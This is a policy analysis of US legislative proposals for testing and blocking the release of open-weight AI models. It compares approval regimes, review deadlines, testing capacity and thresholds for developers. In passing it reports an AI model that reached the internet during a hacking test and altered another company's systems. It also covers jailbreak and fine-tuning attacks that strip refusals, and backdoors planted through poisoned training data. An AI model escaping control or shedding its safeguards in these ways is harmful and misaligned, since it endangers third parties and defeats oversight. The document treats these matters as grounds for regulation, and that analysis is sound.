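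The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption. It argued that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objected to regulation more generally. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

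In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposed both banning open models as a category and exempting them from review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a test of its hacking ability, it reached the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, that decision alone would have removed 1.2 from the review programme.

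Supporters of the exemption can reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but customers fine-tune a closed model on its provider's servers, where the provider can inspect the training data and refuse the job. A better answer is that the government can test the model with its safeguards removed. The different lifecycle of open models is also a better reason for review than for exemption, because the government has only one chance to stop publication.

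On December 3 the administration met six signatories of its AI accord, including Meta and Nvidia, both of which publish model weights. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The milestones they accepted concern internal controls, and none requires a model to pass a test before release.

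### Four proposals for blocking a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent organisations. Because approval amounts to a licence, this bill would be the most exposed to First Amendment limits on licensing if courts decide that weights are speech.

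The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violators would face civil penalties and that the government would have emergency powers against serious and immediate dangers. Testing before internal use would work well for models whose weights are to be released, because evaluators would start while the developer still had the only copy.

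The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is unclear whether an open model still counts as the developer's after someone else has altered it, a problem that also worried SB 1047's opponents.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Their version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensed independent organisations would assess the companies. Trahan's revision has no binding federal safety standards, and it drops the original plan to override state rules, including stronger ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*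 (2026) reported that she published a summary on November 19, but that the bill's text was still not out a week later. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

Anthropic's draft, which it circulated in Congress in October, sets the narrowest grounds for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks of these kinds to the department within 72 hours.

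| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Who can block a model, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models of developers with large AI budgets (July version) | Independent organisations | Commerce secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Introduced in July, under revision |
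| Anthropic's draft | Very large models of developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for the risks listed above | Private draft |

Neither Hashim and colleagues' account of the three congressional proposals nor Baker Botts's account of Anthropic's draft mentions a special clause on open weights. Without one, an open release would face the same rules as a hosted service, provided that "release" or "deployment" includes publishing weights. California's SB 53 settles whether it does in its definitions, and a federal law could do the same.

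The proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act would bar a developer from releasing a model until officials approve it, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the developer release it unless a judge blocks the release. This difference matters most for open weights, because an order issued after release cannot retrieve them.

Words such as "imminent" and "near-term" cause a similar difficulty. A group that downloads a model might need a year to retrain it and obtain laboratory materials, so a judge might find on the day of the upload that the danger was not near-term, although that day would be the last chance to prevent it. A law meant to cover open weights would have to count a danger as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass.

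Anthropic's position has changed since October. On November 30 Amodei published an outline that included independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the earlier draft.

None of these proposals is law, and the bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current one passes them first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In September Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the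 idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee again, has her own framework, which calls for independent audits before developers release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### One model, two kinds of release

Whether an approval law restricts open release depends largely on which version of the model the testers examine. Suppose a company has trained a language model that contains a lot of information about viruses. Testers ask it for help with 100 steps towards making a dangerous virus, and the law forbids releasing any model that gives useful help with more than five of them.

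The hosted service has trained refusals, filters and staff who watch for abuse. Testers who try the usual jailbreaks get useful help with three steps. The version prepared for download has the same refusals but no outside filters, and it helps with four. The testers then fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing, as anyone could after downloading it, and that copy helps with 85 steps.

| Version tested | Hosted service | Open release |
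|---|---|---|
| The model as shipped | 3 steps: allowed | 4 steps: allowed |
| The altered model, for both kinds of release | 85 steps: blocked | 85 steps: blocked |
| The most dangerous version users could obtain | 3 steps: allowed | 85 steps: blocked |

Testing only the model as shipped would let the company publish the weights, and the government's approval might falsely reassure people. Applying the altered model's score to both open and hosted releases would block a hosted service that is acceptably safe. To block only the open release, the law has to match the test to how the company plans to distribute the model.

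More generally, let V(f) be all the versions that outsiders could obtain under a form of release f, and let D(v) be the danger score of version v. The law allows the release if

max D(v) ≤ L, for all v in V(f),

where L is the legal limit. Someone with the weights can do nearly everything a customer of the hosted service can do, and much else, so an open release will almost always score at least as high. If customers can fine-tune the hosted model, testers have to include the versions they could make, which is where MacCarthy's point about closed models applies.

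Although such a rule would not mention open release, it would be stricter on it in practice. But unlike ICFG's compute limit, it would allow the release of an open model of any size that remained harmless after determined retraining. It would also reward developers for leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model or confining it to removable parts. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei called such methods promising but wanted testing to determine whether they make open models safe enough.

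The EU's Code of Practice already matches tests to the way a model is released. The American bills would need a similar instruction, either in the statute or in the regulator's rules. A company could also apply for approval twice, first for the hosted service and later for the weights. Customers could then use the hosted model while testers examined how others might modify it if the weights were released.

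### How long developers would wait

Developers object that a government review would delay useful models in a field where they can lose their lead in a few months. One way to address this is to set a deadline for the review, as the American AI Security Act would. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on November 10. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

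Automatic approval after a missed deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers. It is reasonably safe for a hosted model, because officials could finish the review after release and ask for changes. For open weights, one missed deadline could lead to the permanent release of a dangerous model. A longer review period for weights would reduce that risk, and it would do little harm if the hosted version were already available. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so even a 60-day wait would lengthen the lag by a quarter to a half.

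The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 5.7 months, the rate Lyptus Research measured, it could grow about ninefold in that time (2^(18/5.7) ≈ 8.9). Until most of the testing system existed, officials would have to use emergency orders to stop a dangerous open release.

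Cairncross's complaint that rules go out of date applies more to a number written into law, such as 10^25 FLOP, than to a requirement to pass tests that an agency can revise. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". That flexibility gives officials more discretion and would make it harder for developers to predict which models they could publish.

### Whether the tests are good enough

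A testing requirement can fail because the tests are poor or because nobody has time to run them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan from OpenAI, warns that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. That supports the SAFE AI Act's approach over that of the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. But a rule covering every strong open-weight model would add models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and others to the government's workload.

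Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, defends private testing in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so governments should rely on competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition might produce better tests, but developers might also choose the most lenient verifier. Verifiers of open-weight models would be especially hard to hold accountable, because harm is hard to trace to a particular model. Gottheimer adds that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

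The science of testing models is weaker for biology than for hacking, so setting a pass mark for biology would depend heavily on judgement. Tests can also miss a backdoor. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a language model.

Amodei replies that uncertainty is a reason to test, because the alternative is to assume in advance that open models are dangerous or that they are safe. This is persuasive, but it does not settle what officials should do if the result is unclear. A mistaken approval does more harm when the developer is publishing weights, because officials cannot correct it. That justifies a lower limit for open release, or a margin for retraining methods that nobody has invented yet. If the margin is so wide that hardly any strong model could pass, the approval law is in effect a ban.

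### Sparing small developers

Open-source advocates worry that universities and start-ups could not afford the testing. Sponsors address this by covering only large companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter who says that tying the rules to substantial AI investment lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would have the same effect. However, small firms still could not download a large company's model if regulators blocked its release.

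However, company size is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A small firm could publish a specialised biology model, and a foreign developer with low costs could publish a strong general one, without reaching Anthropic's thresholds. Revenue tests suit open models particularly badly, because a developer that gives its weights away might never earn enough from them to be covered. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, covers a system offered to others only if it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

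The regulator could use a cheap preliminary test to exempt models that are clearly weaker than ones already judged safe to publish, and require full testing only of strong general models and specialised models in dangerous fields. Small developers would still have some work to do, but most would not need to pay for a study in which experts try to turn their model into a weapon.

### Publication as a condition of legal protection

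Leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law while they cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. To get more strong models published, the Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory using this protection should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

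This bargain would require a laboratory that had accepted the protection to publish its model, whereas the approval bills would only permit a developer that passes to do so. The institute wants models that can compete with Chinese ones, are safe enough to publish, and do not threaten the laboratories' intellectual property. It believes such models are possible but concedes that the range is narrow.

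It supports this with CAISI's 2025 tests, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. These results matter to a business whose AI agent reads untrusted messages. They are less relevant to misuse by someone who retrains the model, so the evaluators in this scheme would also need to test altered versions.

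Under this schedule, a laboratory that would rather keep its models closed might offer the weakest one that satisfied the agreement, or do little to help a stronger one pass. Evaluators might also feel pressure to approve a model because its release date was near. Both problems would be smaller if the government chose the evaluators and a failed test postponed the release without penalty.

The bargain would not stop companies outside it, American or Chinese, from publishing dangerous models. Congress could combine it with an approval law, so that companies published more of the models that passed and none that failed. Users would then lose less when the government blocked a release, because they would more often have a strong approved model to use instead.
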